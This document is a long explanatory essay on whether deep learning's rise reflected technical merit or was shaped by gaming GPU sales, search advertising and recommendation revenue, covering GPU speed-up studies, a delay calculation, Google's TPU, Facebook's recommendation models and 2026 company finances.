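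Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They objected, among other things, that the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first and last days but used four-day averages for the QWERTY group, which hid some of that group's progress. The US government ran a trial in 1956 and kept QWERTY. Three later studies put Dvorak between 2 and 6 per cent ahead, so it may be slightly better, but perhaps not enough to justify retraining everyone.

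Video recorders are a second counterexample. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but this early lead did not protect it. VHS reached American shops in 1977 with a larger cassette and the longer recording time that buyers wanted, and it was outselling Betamax within months.

Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that the owner of a promising technology can pay people to adopt it early. In the earlier example of a worse technology winning, A started at 10 and gained 0.1 with each adoption, while B started at 8 and gained 0.2. The owner of B could win over the first adopter by paying just over 2, the second by paying just over 1.8, and so on. After ten adopters and little more than 11 in total payments, B is worth as much as A and the owner can stop paying. Over 100 adopters, B would create total benefits of 1,790, compared with 1,495 for A, so the owner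 could easily recover the cost from later users.

Nobody owned neural networks, so no company could expect to recover such payments, but a public funder does not have to. CIFAR could wait for results, and its support worked much like the early payments in this example.

### Which degree fits deep learning

The rise of deep learning was an avoidable failure only if someone around 2012 knew of a better method and had a realistic way to get researchers to adopt it. There is no good evidence of either. Advocates of brain-like spiking networks, for instance, had a plausible idea but no results comparable to deep learning's in speech recognition. If a neglected approach eventually proves superior, choosing deep learning will have been a second-degree case, a mistake that nobody could have recognised at the time.

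Funders who preferred other methods to neural networks in the early 1990s may have judged the evidence correctly, although the objections some people raised make the neglect look more like an avoidable mistake. In 1992 Hinton predicted in *Scientific American* that neural networks would sooner or later converge on the learning methods that evolution had discovered, but his confidence did not mean he knew this. Twenty years later he and his colleagues wrote that in the early 1990s neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms had been good enough to train deep networks on large amounts of data.

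Revenue may still have selected the winner even if no market failed, as it would have if two paradigms were equally promising and gaming money decided between them. Liebowitz and Margolis also set a demanding standard, since they do not count an alternative as available if arranging it would have cost more than it gained. Their argument weakens the claim that AI took an avoidable wrong turn much more than it weakens the claim that a different source of money would have led to a different kind of AI.

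### Merit depends on the machine

Supporters of the revenue explanation can reply that researchers have only measured merit on the hardware they had. In speech recognition, for example, Gaussian mixtures were easy to train on large clusters of ordinary computers, and Hinton and colleagues called the difficulty of doing the same with deep networks the biggest disadvantage of those networks. The most effective remedy was a GPU, which made training 10 to 100 times faster. A laboratory with a cluster but no GPUs might have ranked Gaussian mixtures above deep networks only because it could not have finished training the networks.

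The same reply applies to Sutton. Computation becomes cheaper on particular machines that do some calculations better than others, rather than in general. The program that beat Kasparov ran on special chess hardware that would have been little use for training a neural network. Even the publicly funded software relied on the games market. In the talk *Stream Programming Environments*, Hanrahan (2004), one of the Stanford researchers, explained that games and media drove sales of graphics chips, so that every PC now came with a high-performance parallel computer worth $50.

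The reply is right that cheap GPUs made the contest possible, but a method could run well on them and still lose. By 2008, Catanzaro and colleagues had made support vector machines run many times faster on a gaming card, yet support vector machines still lost ground to neural networks. On the Switchboard speech recognition benchmark, the older Gaussian mixture models needed more than six times as much training data to match neural networks.

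### Questions that could decide between them

The two views make different predictions that historians can at least partly check, including how long deep learning would have been delayed without gaming cards. If researchers could have trained useful deep networks on other machines within a few years, deep learning would probably have won on merit anyway, but a delay of several decades would have given some other method time to establish itself.

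The case also depends on how rival methods performed with the same chips, data and engineering effort, and on whether anyone made that comparison before most researchers had switched to deep learning. Finally, it depends on when companies with different sources of income switched. If those that sold advertising, software and hardware all did so at about the same time, their products are unlikely to have determined the choice. But revenue may have influenced the choice, as well as funding the work, if the first to switch were the companies whose products generated the most clicks and pictures to learn from.

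## Would deep learning have come without gaming graphics cards?

How much later deep learning would have come without games depends on how much faster gaming cards trained neural networks than other machines did, and on who could have afforded enough of those other machines. Researchers measured the speed difference repeatedly between 2005 and 2013. During the same years, Google trained a very large network without graphics cards, which is the closest thing to a test of how deep learning would have developed without them.

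### The arithmetic of drawing

A game stores a character as a mesh of triangles. To turn the character, the graphics card multiplies the coordinates of every corner by the same small table of numbers. Take a corner at (10, 5) and a turn whose table has the rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The new position is:

x = 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 5

y = 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10

A neural-network layer with two inputs and two outputs does the same calculation, with its weights as the table. The game repeats it for every corner in every frame, and training repeats it for every neuron and example. Within one frame or one layer, no result depends on another, so a chip can compute many at once.

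In 2005, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, described how to train a neural network on a graphics card by setting up its calculations as drawing tasks. Graphics cards of the time ran short programs called pixel shaders, once for each pixel, to calculate its colour. The researchers stored weights and inputs as if they were surface textures and had the card draw a rectangle whose colours were the results. Multiplying numbers this way was easy, but adding up the products was awkward because no pixel could read the value of another. The card had to draw further rectangles that each did part of the addition. Training a small network took about twenty different shaders.

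Some of the cards were too imprecise for training. ATI's Radeon X800 calculated with 24-bit numbers, and because training consists of many tiny changes to the weights, rounding left the network with about twice as many errors as one trained on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA's GeForce 6800 Ultra used 32 bits and matched the processor's accuracy. It trained the largest network 3.3 times as fast as a basic program on a Pentium 4, but Intel's mathematics library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast without any graphics card.

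Steinkraus and colleagues had also considered support vector machines, hidden Markov models and decision trees, but ruled them out because these methods needed to access memory too often. So in 2005, gaming cards suited neural networks better than their main rivals. The researchers accepted the card's quirks because projects to build specialised machine-learning hardware had usually ended "in disaster", and one of the researchers had seen several fail. A high-end gaming card cost $200–500, and the next generation would run the same program faster.

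### What CUDA changed

NVIDIA released the first version of CUDA in 2007. It let programmers write calculations for graphics cards in a language similar to C, which many already knew, instead of having to express them as graphics operations.

*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes how programs ran on a GeForce GTX 280. The card had 240 small cores in 30 groups of eight. A programmer divided the work into blocks, each of which ran on one group, and divided each block into threads, the individual sequences of instructions. Threads in the same block could share a small, very fast memory and wait for each other, so they could add up the results of many multiplications without drawing anything. The main remaining difficulty was the slow connection between the card and the rest of the computer, so Raina and colleagues kept all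 the weights on the card and sent it training examples in large batches.

A single researcher could now write the necessary software. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, a University of Toronto report, describes a program its author wrote after finding none for the general two-dimensional convolution that convolutional networks need.

CUDA also made gaming cards suitable for more methods besides neural networks. Support vector machines were on the 2005 list of unsuitable methods, yet by 2008 Catanzaro's team was training them on a GeForce card at many times the speed of an ordinary processor. But neural networks probably needed the help more. Raina and colleagues note that programmers could easily spread several popular methods, including simple support vector machines, over the cores of an ordinary processor, with each core handling some of the examples and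 the program combining the results at the end. Deep networks are harder to divide up, as the speech researchers also found, because each adjustment of the weights depends on the one before. Graphics cards eased this problem, which those other methods did not have, by speeding up each adjustment.

This is some of the best evidence that gaming revenue did more than make computation cheaper for everyone, although it concerns speed, not accuracy.

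### The experiments, 2006 to 2012

The early gains from graphics cards were modest. Chellapilla and colleagues (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, rearranged each convolution into one large matrix multiplication. With a well-tuned library, this made an ordinary processor 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast at recognising characters. A graphics card reached 3.1 to 4.1 times the original speed, so it was perhaps a third faster than the ordinary processor running the improved code.

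Three years later the gap was much wider. Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, in which each layer learns to model the one below it from unlabelled data. Their GTX 280 graphics card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a two-core processor. The processor ran one of the best mathematics libraries available, so careless programming on that side cannot explain much of the difference. The speedup was greatest for the largest networks. With 45 million weights, the card got through a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the processor took more than a day. A design that used many small matrices ran only about ten times as fast on the card.

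Earlier deep belief networks had between one and four million weights. On a graphics card, Raina and colleagues could train one with about 100 million in roughly a day, which would have taken several weeks on a conventional processor. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported a roughly hundredfold speed-up for convolutional networks, enough to make training on high-resolution photographs practical.

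None of this showed that larger networks were better than rival methods. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested that in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The leading entries had been getting more complicated, and many were elaborate support vector machines. Cireşan and colleagues went back to plain layered networks and ordinary backpropagation, but made the networks large and trained them on slightly distorted versions of the digits, so that the same image was rarely used twice.

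Their best network had 12.1 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 per cent. The previous record was 0.39 per cent, or four more errors. The more important result was that a decades-old algorithm now matched more sophisticated methods without any important new idea. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280, which ran the network's calculations 40 times as fast as the computer's processor. On the processor alone, the same run would have taken about six months. The researchers concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

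The experiment that convinced the wider field came in 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). Training took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 cards, which had sold for about $500 each when new. The network won the ImageNet competition by about ten percentage points.

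### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve graphics cards

Google had meanwhile shown that a company could train a large neural network without graphics cards if it owned enough ordinary computers. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a network trained on unlabelled images for three days, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Some of its neurons came to respond to particular kinds of object, including human faces and cats.

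In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) rebuilt the experiment with three servers, each containing four GeForce GTX 680 cards. Hooker's account of two processor cores and four GPUs seems to describe just one of these servers, which had two processors with four cores each. The new network had about 1.8 billion weights and trained in a couple of days on ten million images from YouTube. Its best neuron for faces was right 88.2 per cent of the time and its best for cats 73.0 per cent. Guessing would have been right 64.7 per cent of the time.

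With 16 servers, the researchers trained a network of 11.2 billion weights in about three days. Its best neurons were 86.5 per cent accurate for faces and 69.4 per cent for cats, slightly worse than those of the smaller network. Cheap hardware could now train larger networks than researchers knew how to use well, at least for learning without labels.

The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million and that of the GPU system at around $20,000. The $20,000 probably refers to the three-server version, because the 64 cards in sixteen servers would alone have cost $32,000 at $500 each. If so, the GPU system cost about one-fiftieth as much as Google's equipment.

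The comparison exaggerates what Google gave up, because a company can use ordinary servers for other work before and after a training run. If the equipment lasted three years, a three-day run would use up about $2,700 of its value, plus electricity and the engineers' time. Training on servers could also be faster. Google's researchers reported in 2012 that a cluster could train a modest speech network in less than a tenth of the time a GPU took.

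Google continued in this way after a network trained on graphics cards won the 2012 ImageNet contest. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes GoogLeNet, the 22-layer network Google entered in the 2014 contest. According to *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), Google trained it on ordinary processors, and it was significantly more accurate than the 2012 winner with a twelfth of the weights. So by 2014 a leading image-recognition network could be trained without graphics cards. GoogLeNet still depended on them indirectly, because its designers were building on two years of work that the 2012 result had set off.

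### How long the delay would have been

A simple calculation gives the size of the delay for a laboratory with a fixed budget. Suppose that GPUs provide k times as much computation per dollar as ordinary processors, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every d years. Without GPUs, the laboratory has to wait until ordinary processors have improved by a factor of k. After t years they have improved by a factor of 2^(t/d), so the delay is:

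t = d × log₂(k)

With k = 10 and d = 2, this is 2 × 3.32, or about 6.6 years.

Neither number is certain. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, which means doubling every 1 to 1.5 years. Two years may be more realistic for the period after 2005, when processor makers were struggling to raise the speed of a single core. The measured speed-ups for k range from about 10 to 70. The table gives the delay in years.

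| Advantage of GPUs (k) | Doubling every year | Doubling every 1.5 years | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| 70 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 |

These speed-ups slightly overstate k, because a card adds to the price of the computer. If a $1,000 machine runs 40 times as fast with a $500 card, it does about 27 times as much work per dollar. Halving k shortens the delay by only d years, so such corrections don't change it much. On these figures, a small laboratory would have repeated the 2012 ImageNet result between 2015 and 2024.

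A buyer who can spend k times as much has no delay, and one who can spend m times as much waits d × log₂(k/m) years. If k is 40 and d is 2, a laboratory that raises its budget tenfold waits 4 years instead of 10.6. Larger budgets were realistic in 2012 because the sums were small. Krizhevsky and colleagues used about $1,000 worth of cards, so even with k = 70 the same computation would have required about $70,000 of ordinary hardware. Many university departments could have found that much for a project they believed in, and the amount was trivial for Google or Microsoft.

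However, buying 70 times as many processors is not quite the same as having a chip 70 times as fast. Cireşan and colleagues thought clusters were a poor solution because of the delays in sending data between computers. In an example from Coates and colleagues, a GPU could work out how to adjust 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but copying the adjustments to another machine over an ordinary network would take at least eight seconds. Google had written software called DistBelief to divide a neural network among many machines. A department with $70,000 would have needed similar software as well as the processors.

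### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives the date of a single training run, but researchers find a good design by trying many. At five and a half days per run, Krizhevsky's two cards could complete about 66 runs a year. Hardware 40 times slower would have managed one or two. A team with so few attempts has to guess well, and may give up on an approach that needed only a small adjustment.

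The number of teams matters too. Coates and colleagues wrote that Google's 1,000 machines were probably beyond the reach of most deep-learning researchers, and hoped that cheaper equipment would let many more people experiment with very large networks. Small academic groups in Toronto and Lugano produced the 2010 and 2012 results. Without gaming cards, deep learning might have developed inside a handful of companies, with fewer published results and fewer students trained in it. If Arthur's model applies, such a slow start would have set neural networks back more than the table shows.

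Google's cluster is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because Andrew Ng, one of the researchers behind it, had co-written the 2009 paper in which Raina and colleagues used a gaming card to train much larger networks than before. Someone at Google might have thought of using a million dollars' worth of hardware on a neural network anyway, but at least one of the people who did so already knew from experience what graphics cards made possible.

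The formula also makes the delay look too long by assuming that nobody would have built another cheap parallel chip. Stream Processors Inc. had one that was developed independently of games, and scientific computing or film-making might eventually have provided enough customers for such a chip. But players' spending also helped push down the price of computation, so without it d might have been longer. At d = 3 and k = 10, the delay is ten years.

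Deep learning would probably have arrived without gaming cards, but later and under corporate control from an earlier stage. A delay of three to twelve years is much shorter than the decades it had already survived, and its Canadian funders had shown they were willing to wait. The companies with the largest collections of speech and pictures could have moved sooner than anyone else. A rival method would have had the best chance of winning if the delay had been near the upper end of that range, because it would have had ten years to gain the software, trained people and commercial users that neural networks gained after 2012, but no one has identified a rival that was improving fast enough to do so.

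### When AI could pay for its own chips

NVIDIA no longer depends much on gamers for revenue. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres, or about 93 per cent according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). American regulators have begun to look into the company's accounting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, but the inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges. Only an enormous correction to the reported figures would make gaming the larger business again.

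Nvidia no longer publishes gaming's exact share of its revenue. In its accounts for the quarter that ended in April 2026, it merged gaming with professional graphics, cars and other products in a segment called Edge Computing, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026). Subtracting data-centre revenue from the total leaves $8.2 billion for the October quarter, or 7 per cent of revenue, and gaming is only part of that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports sales of graphics solutions as a separate segment* breaks revenue down by type of product, and puts graphics hardware of all kinds at about $7.1 billion of the $81.6 billion total between February and April 2026.

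Nvidia's data-centre sales first exceeded its gaming sales in the quarter that ended in July 2020, and first did so over a full year in fiscal 2023. In fiscal 2016, which ended more than three years after the ImageNet result, gaming brought in about $2.8 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue. Data centres brought in $339 million, or 7 per cent, and some data-centre customers were doing scientific work unrelated to AI.

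NVIDIA spent about $1.3 billion on research and development that year, nearly four times its data-centre sales. Its accounts do not separate the cost of CUDA from the rest, so nobody outside the company can say how much gamers contributed to the software that AI researchers used. But AI customers could not have supported a company of that size in 2016, let alone in 2007. They might have supported a smaller one with a single product, since by Hooker's estimate a new generation of chip cost tens of millions of dollars to develop. Without gaming, the internet companies would most likely have paid for it, since they already owned thousands of ordinary processors and had a use for something faster.

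## Did search ads and recommendation choose deep learning or only pay for it?

Advertisers were already paying Google and Facebook billions of dollars a year when the two companies began hiring deep-learning researchers in the early 2010s. The programs that chose which ads to show still used older methods, so the companies spent advertising revenue on deep learning before their advertising depended on it. Deep networks reached search results, video recommendations and social-media feeds a few years later.

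### What a predicted click is worth

An advertiser on a search engine usually pays only when someone clicks. To choose between two ads, the search engine needs to know how much each advertiser will pay for a click and how likely a click is. In the simplest case:

expected revenue per display = bid × predicted click rate

Suppose a hotel chain bids $2.00 per click and a guesthouse bids $0.50 on the same search, and 1 per cent of people would click the chain's ad while 6 per cent would click the guesthouse's. Each display of the chain's ad is worth 2.00 × 0.01 = $0.02 to the search company, and each display of the guesthouse's is worth 0.50 × 0.06 = $0.03, so the lower bid should win. If the program wrongly estimates the guesthouse's click rate at 3 per cent, it calculates that ad's value as $0.015 and shows the chain's instead, and the company loses an average of one cent per display. Over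 a billion displays, the same mistake would cost $10 million.

Google's real auction also sets the order of the ads and the price of each click, but it relies on the same kind of prediction. Because so much revenue depended on these predictions, Google had a strong reason to use deep networks if they predicted clicks better at a reasonable cost.

### Clicks without deep networks

In 2013 it was using logistic regression, a statistical method decades older than the company. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe how the system worked. Each feature of the search and the ad has a weight. The program adds up the weights of the features that are present to get a score s, and converts it into a probability:

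p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

If the starting weight is −4.0, a search for Lisbon combined with an ad that mentions Lisbon adds 0.8, and a search from a phone adds 0.4, then s is −2.8 and the predicted click rate, p, is 5.7 per cent. After the person clicks or doesn't, the program changes each of the three weights by a small learning rate times (y − p), where y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.1, a click raises each weight by 0.094, and the prediction for the next search with the same features rises to 7.5 per cent. If the person doesn't click, each weight falls by 0.006.

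Google's models had billions of possible features, but a typical example contained only hundreds. The program changed only the weights for those features, which saved a great deal of computation. It could read each example just once, as it arrived.

This is the same calculation as a single-layer neural network with one output. McMahan and colleagues noted that their training method resembled that of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. Leaving out the extra layers let them handle larger datasets and models than any others they knew of.

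One of the most useful changes McMahan and colleagues made to Google's ad system was to give every weight its own learning rate, so that the weights of rare features could still change quickly after those of common features had settled. This cut their main measure of error by 11.2 per cent, and they considered even 1 per cent a large gain. They also tried dropout, a technique from deep learning that randomly ignores some of the inputs during training. It had worked well for recognising images, but in the ad system it never helped and usually made the predictions worse. They thought this was because an ad example has so few features that ignoring some throws information away.

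Facebook used a different combination, which Xinran He and colleagues at the company described in 2014. Their system ran each ad display through many decision trees, which sort cases by applying a series of tests, and fed the endpoint reached in each tree into logistic regression. The trees could pick up combinations of features that logistic regression would miss unless an engineer had written them in. The hybrid predicted clicks over 3 per cent better than either method alone.

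Advertising had clearly favoured methods that learn from data over hand-written rules, since no team of experts could have written and updated billions of rules. But it had not favoured deep learning over other kinds of learning. If anything, the need to make billions of predictions a day, with little computation for each, favoured models with a single layer.

### The Netflix Prize

A public contest had already compared several recommendation methods on the same data. In 2006 Netflix, which earned its money from subscriptions, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings from some 480,000 customers.

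Many of the best entries used matrix factorisation, which gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers learned from the ratings. If a customer has the numbers (1.2, −0.5) and a film has (0.8, 0.4), the program multiplies them in pairs and adds the results: 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.76. It predicts that this customer will rate the film 0.76 stars above the average.

A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the Netflix Prize in 2009 with a 10.06 per cent improvement, by blending the results of hundreds of models. Netflix never used the winning entry. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the work, and that by then many customers were streaming films instead of ordering DVDs, which gave Netflix new kinds of data.

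Netflix used two methods from an entry that had won an interim prize in 2007. One was matrix factorisation, with a typical error of 0.8914 stars. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with one hidden layer that Hinton and his students in Toronto had adapted to film ratings, with an error of 0.8990. Blending the two reduced the error to 0.88. The same money and data had supported both methods, and the neural network did about as well as matrix factorisation without replacing it.

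### Advertising money reaches deep learning

Google Brain began in 2011 as a project of Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng, and soon produced a neural network that ran on 16,000 processor cores and learned to recognise cats. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company with no product whose only members were Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Google reportedly paid $44 million, after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid. The following January it bought DeepMind, replacing the private investors who had funded it.

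These were small purchases for Google. Its advertising revenue in 2013 was about $50 billion, so DNNresearch cost roughly eight hours of ad revenue and DeepMind a little over four days.

Search ads and recommendation only paid for deep learning. Google's engineers presented their single-layer ad system in August 2013, five months after the company bought DNNresearch, so Google was not buying a method that its main product already used. It had seen what deep networks could do in speech and image recognition. Microsoft had seen the same results and bid for the same company, although it earned most of its income from software. This suggests that a technology company with other revenue would have made the same choice, but the comparison is imperfect because Microsoft also ran a search engine.

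Facebook hired Yann LeCun in late 2013 to lead a new AI laboratory. In an April 2024 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*), Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said Facebook had thought of the laboratory as a research group, not a product. He said he had expected its discoveries to improve everything the company did, and that they had.

### A chip for voice search

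The case that these products influenced which technology was chosen, and didn't only pay for it, is stronger for hardware. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers discussed putting GPUs or specially designed chips in the company's data centres from 2006 onward. They decided against it because few programs would benefit, and those programs could run almost for free on idle servers. Advertising had paid for so many ordinary processors that for several years Google had little reason to buy anything else.

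In 2013, Google estimated that it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and deep networks recognised their speech. It began an urgent project to build a chip called the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, and had it running in data centres 15 months later. The first version only ran networks that were already trained, and Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

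At the centre of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, or 65,536 in total. Numbers move across the grid in step, and every number that enters takes part in 256 multiplications before it leaves, which saves the energy of fetching it from memory each time. Each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At 700 million cycles a second, this gives:

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

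The chip reached this speed partly by using 8-bit whole numbers, which are much less precise than the numbers used in training but usually precise enough to run a trained network.

Google's products also determined how fast each answer had to arrive. People use a service less when it gets even slightly slower, so the developers of one popular network set a limit of 7 milliseconds for 99 per cent of requests. GPUs work best when they process many requests together, but the limit left little time to collect them. The table shows how many requests each chip could handle at or close to the limit.

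| Chip | Requests per second | Share of the chip's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell processor | 5,482 | 42% |
| NVIDIA K80 GPU | 13,461 | 37% |
| TPU | 225,000 | 80% |

The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the Intel processor and 15 times as fast as the GPU across Google's actual mix of work. The results varied widely, and the TPU was no faster than the GPU on one of the six test networks. Google's own engineers ran the tests. They used NVIDIA's K80 instead of a newer GPU because the newer one's memory lacked the error protection that Google required.

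Google was building TPUs for its own products, and in July 2016 plain layered networks accounted for 61 per cent of the TPUs in use. Another 29 per cent ran long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence such as a sentence one step at a time. Convolutional networks made up only 5 per cent. Yet all nine papers on neural-network chips at a leading computer-architecture conference that year were about convolutional networks, because academic engineers were following contests such as ImageNet, which those networks had won.

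Google had already found that deep networks recognised speech better, so voice search was not the reason it chose deep learning, but voice search did lead it to build the TPU, a chip that was good at neural networks and of little use for anything else. The TPU is also evidence that an internet company could pay for such a chip without sales to gamers, although gaming cards had already helped to show that deep networks worked.

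### Whether the TPU narrowed later choices

A team at Google that wanted to use decision trees or support vector machines in a product after 2015 would have had to run them on ordinary processors, without the TPU's large savings. Some neural networks were also at a disadvantage, because the first TPU could not save time by skipping zeros in its tables of numbers. Jouppi and colleagues had left this feature out so they could finish the chip sooner, and said it would have high priority in later designs. Barham and Isard's trouble with capsule networks in 2019 shows that unusual calculations could still run badly on Google's chips.

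The TPU may also have given Google a reason to look for alternatives to LSTMs. When it ran the two LSTMs in the tests, its multipliers were active in only 8 to 11 per cent of cycles, because they spent much of the time waiting for weights from memory. On the better-suited of the two convolutional networks, they were active in 78 per cent. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a training sentence at once and so keeps such a chip much busier. It soon replaced LSTMs in translation and later became the basis of chat assistants.

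The TPU deserves little credit for this, though. "Attention Is All You Need" reports training the original transformer on eight NVIDIA GPUs, which also favour large matrix multiplications. The first TPU could not train networks, so it could make a new method expensive to put into a product but could not stop anyone from trying it.

Google now also sells the chips to other companies as complete systems. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these sales contributed meaningfully to the growth of Google's cloud business in the third quarter of 2026. Hardware that Google first built for its own voice search is therefore becoming an option for other AI developers.

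### Deep learning enters the products

In 2015 Google announced that it was using a neural network called RankBrain to help rank search results. RankBrain represents words as lists of numbers, so the search engine can treat an unfamiliar query like similar ones. It was one of the six networks in the TPU tests.

YouTube switched its recommendations to neural networks at about the same time. Its previous system had used matrix factorisation, as the best Netflix entries did. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the new system, in which one network picks a few hundred videos from millions and a second ranks them. The networks had about a billion weights and learned from hundreds of billions of examples.

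YouTube's ranking network predicted how long people would watch, because ranking by clicks tends to promote videos with misleading titles. In YouTube's tests, a version with no hidden layers misordered pairs of videos that accounted for 41.6 per cent of watch time. Three hidden layers reduced this to 34.6 per cent. Depth improved a product that earned money from advertising, so YouTube had a commercial reason to keep it.

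But YouTube was following a change that had begun elsewhere. Covington and Adams describe a "fundamental paradigm shift" across Google's products towards using deep learning for nearly every learning problem. Viewing records then made deep learning more valuable to the company, so recommendation did more to reinforce that choice than to make it.

Facebook's feeds are the best place to look for evidence that recommendation influenced which kind of AI was built, because they used so much computing power. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*, found that recommendation took up more than 79 per cent of the processor cycles that a Facebook data centre spent running trained AI models. That year Facebook released a public version of this kind of network, the deep learning recommendation model (DLRM).

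These networks use an unusual method to predict whether a person will click on a post. Most of what Facebook knows about a user is a list of items, such as pages the person has liked, out of millions of possibilities. The network keeps a large table with a row of 32 or 64 numbers for each possible item. To describe a user, it adds together the rows for that person's items. Ordinary layers then combine the sum with other information, such as the user's age, to make the prediction.

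Looking up rows involves very little arithmetic. If each number takes four bytes, the computer does about one addition for every four bytes it reads, or 0.25 operations per byte. Gupta and colleagues also measured 0.25, compared with 18 for an ordinary layer and 141 for a convolutional one. The rows are also scattered around memory, so the processor often has to wait for them. A chip full of multipliers can't help much with this part, and in 2019 Facebook ran its recommendations on ordinary Intel processors.

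Older methods also remained in use. Facebook could have thousands of posts to choose from each time someone opened the app, and often used logistic regression to cut the number before a larger network ranked the rest.

Gupta and colleagues complained that recommendation, which relies on these table lookups, received relatively little research attention, and that most new chips and techniques were for other kinds of network. If revenue alone determined what AI researchers worked on, the lookups should have become one of the field's main subjects. The paper's figures come from one company and cover only the running of finished models, not training. Still, one of the most profitable uses of deep learning had little influence on the rest of the field. Within Facebook, revenue paid for deep learning and selected a particular form of it, but that form didn't become the basis of chat assistants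 or agents.

### GPUs for Reels

Recommendation did have a large effect on Meta's supply of chips. Instagram and Facebook used to show people mainly posts from accounts they followed. To compete with TikTok, Meta introduced a short-video feed called Reels and began recommending posts from strangers, which increased the number of posts it could show each user from thousands to hundreds of millions. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta didn't have enough GPUs to train the larger models this required and fell behind.

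He then decided to order twice as many GPUs as Reels and the other feeds needed, in case something else came along. He thought the extra chips would go towards training some kind of large model, probably one related to recommending content. Meta ended up using many of the chips for Llama, its family of language models.

Zuckerberg was speaking after the decision had turned out well, and people tend to remember such decisions as more deliberate than they were. But his story isn't especially flattering, since he presented the order as a reaction to a mistake. Language models also did not use most of the company's chips. Meta planned to have about 350,000 GPUs by the end of 2024, and the two large clusters it had built to train its biggest models had at most 24,000 each, together at most about one-seventh of the total. Much of the rest trained and ran recommendation systems.

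This was mainly funding, because other laboratories had already settled on neural networks for language and Meta was very unlikely to choose anything else. It also influenced the choice slightly, since once Meta owned tens of thousands of spare GPUs, a project that could use them was much cheaper to start than one that needed different hardware.

Meta's products also influenced what its language models learned, at least for a while. Zuckerberg said that the company gave programming low priority in Llama 2 because few people would ask coding questions in WhatsApp. It then found that training on code made a model better at reasoning about other subjects, so within about a year it changed that priority and used much more code to train Llama 3.

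### Advertising and capital spending in 2026

Advertising still brings in most of the revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and nearly all of it at Meta. The table gives their results for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars. Alphabet's advertising figure comes from *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and Meta's figures come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. At both companies, that spending now goes mostly into data centres and chips for AI.

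| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 127.6 | 64.6 |
| Advertising revenue | 82.0 | 63.1 |
| Capital spending | 51.4 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | −2.1 |

The advertising business is still growing. According to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), people clicked on 8 per cent more Google ads than a year earlier, and advertisers paid 4 per cent more per click. Together these increases come to about 12 per cent, which matches the growth in search revenue reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

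Capital spending is growing much faster. Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled in a year and exceeded the operating profit of Search, YouTube and its other consumer services by about $12 billion. Rijo reports that Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion during the quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was still positive, at $19.7 billion. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026.

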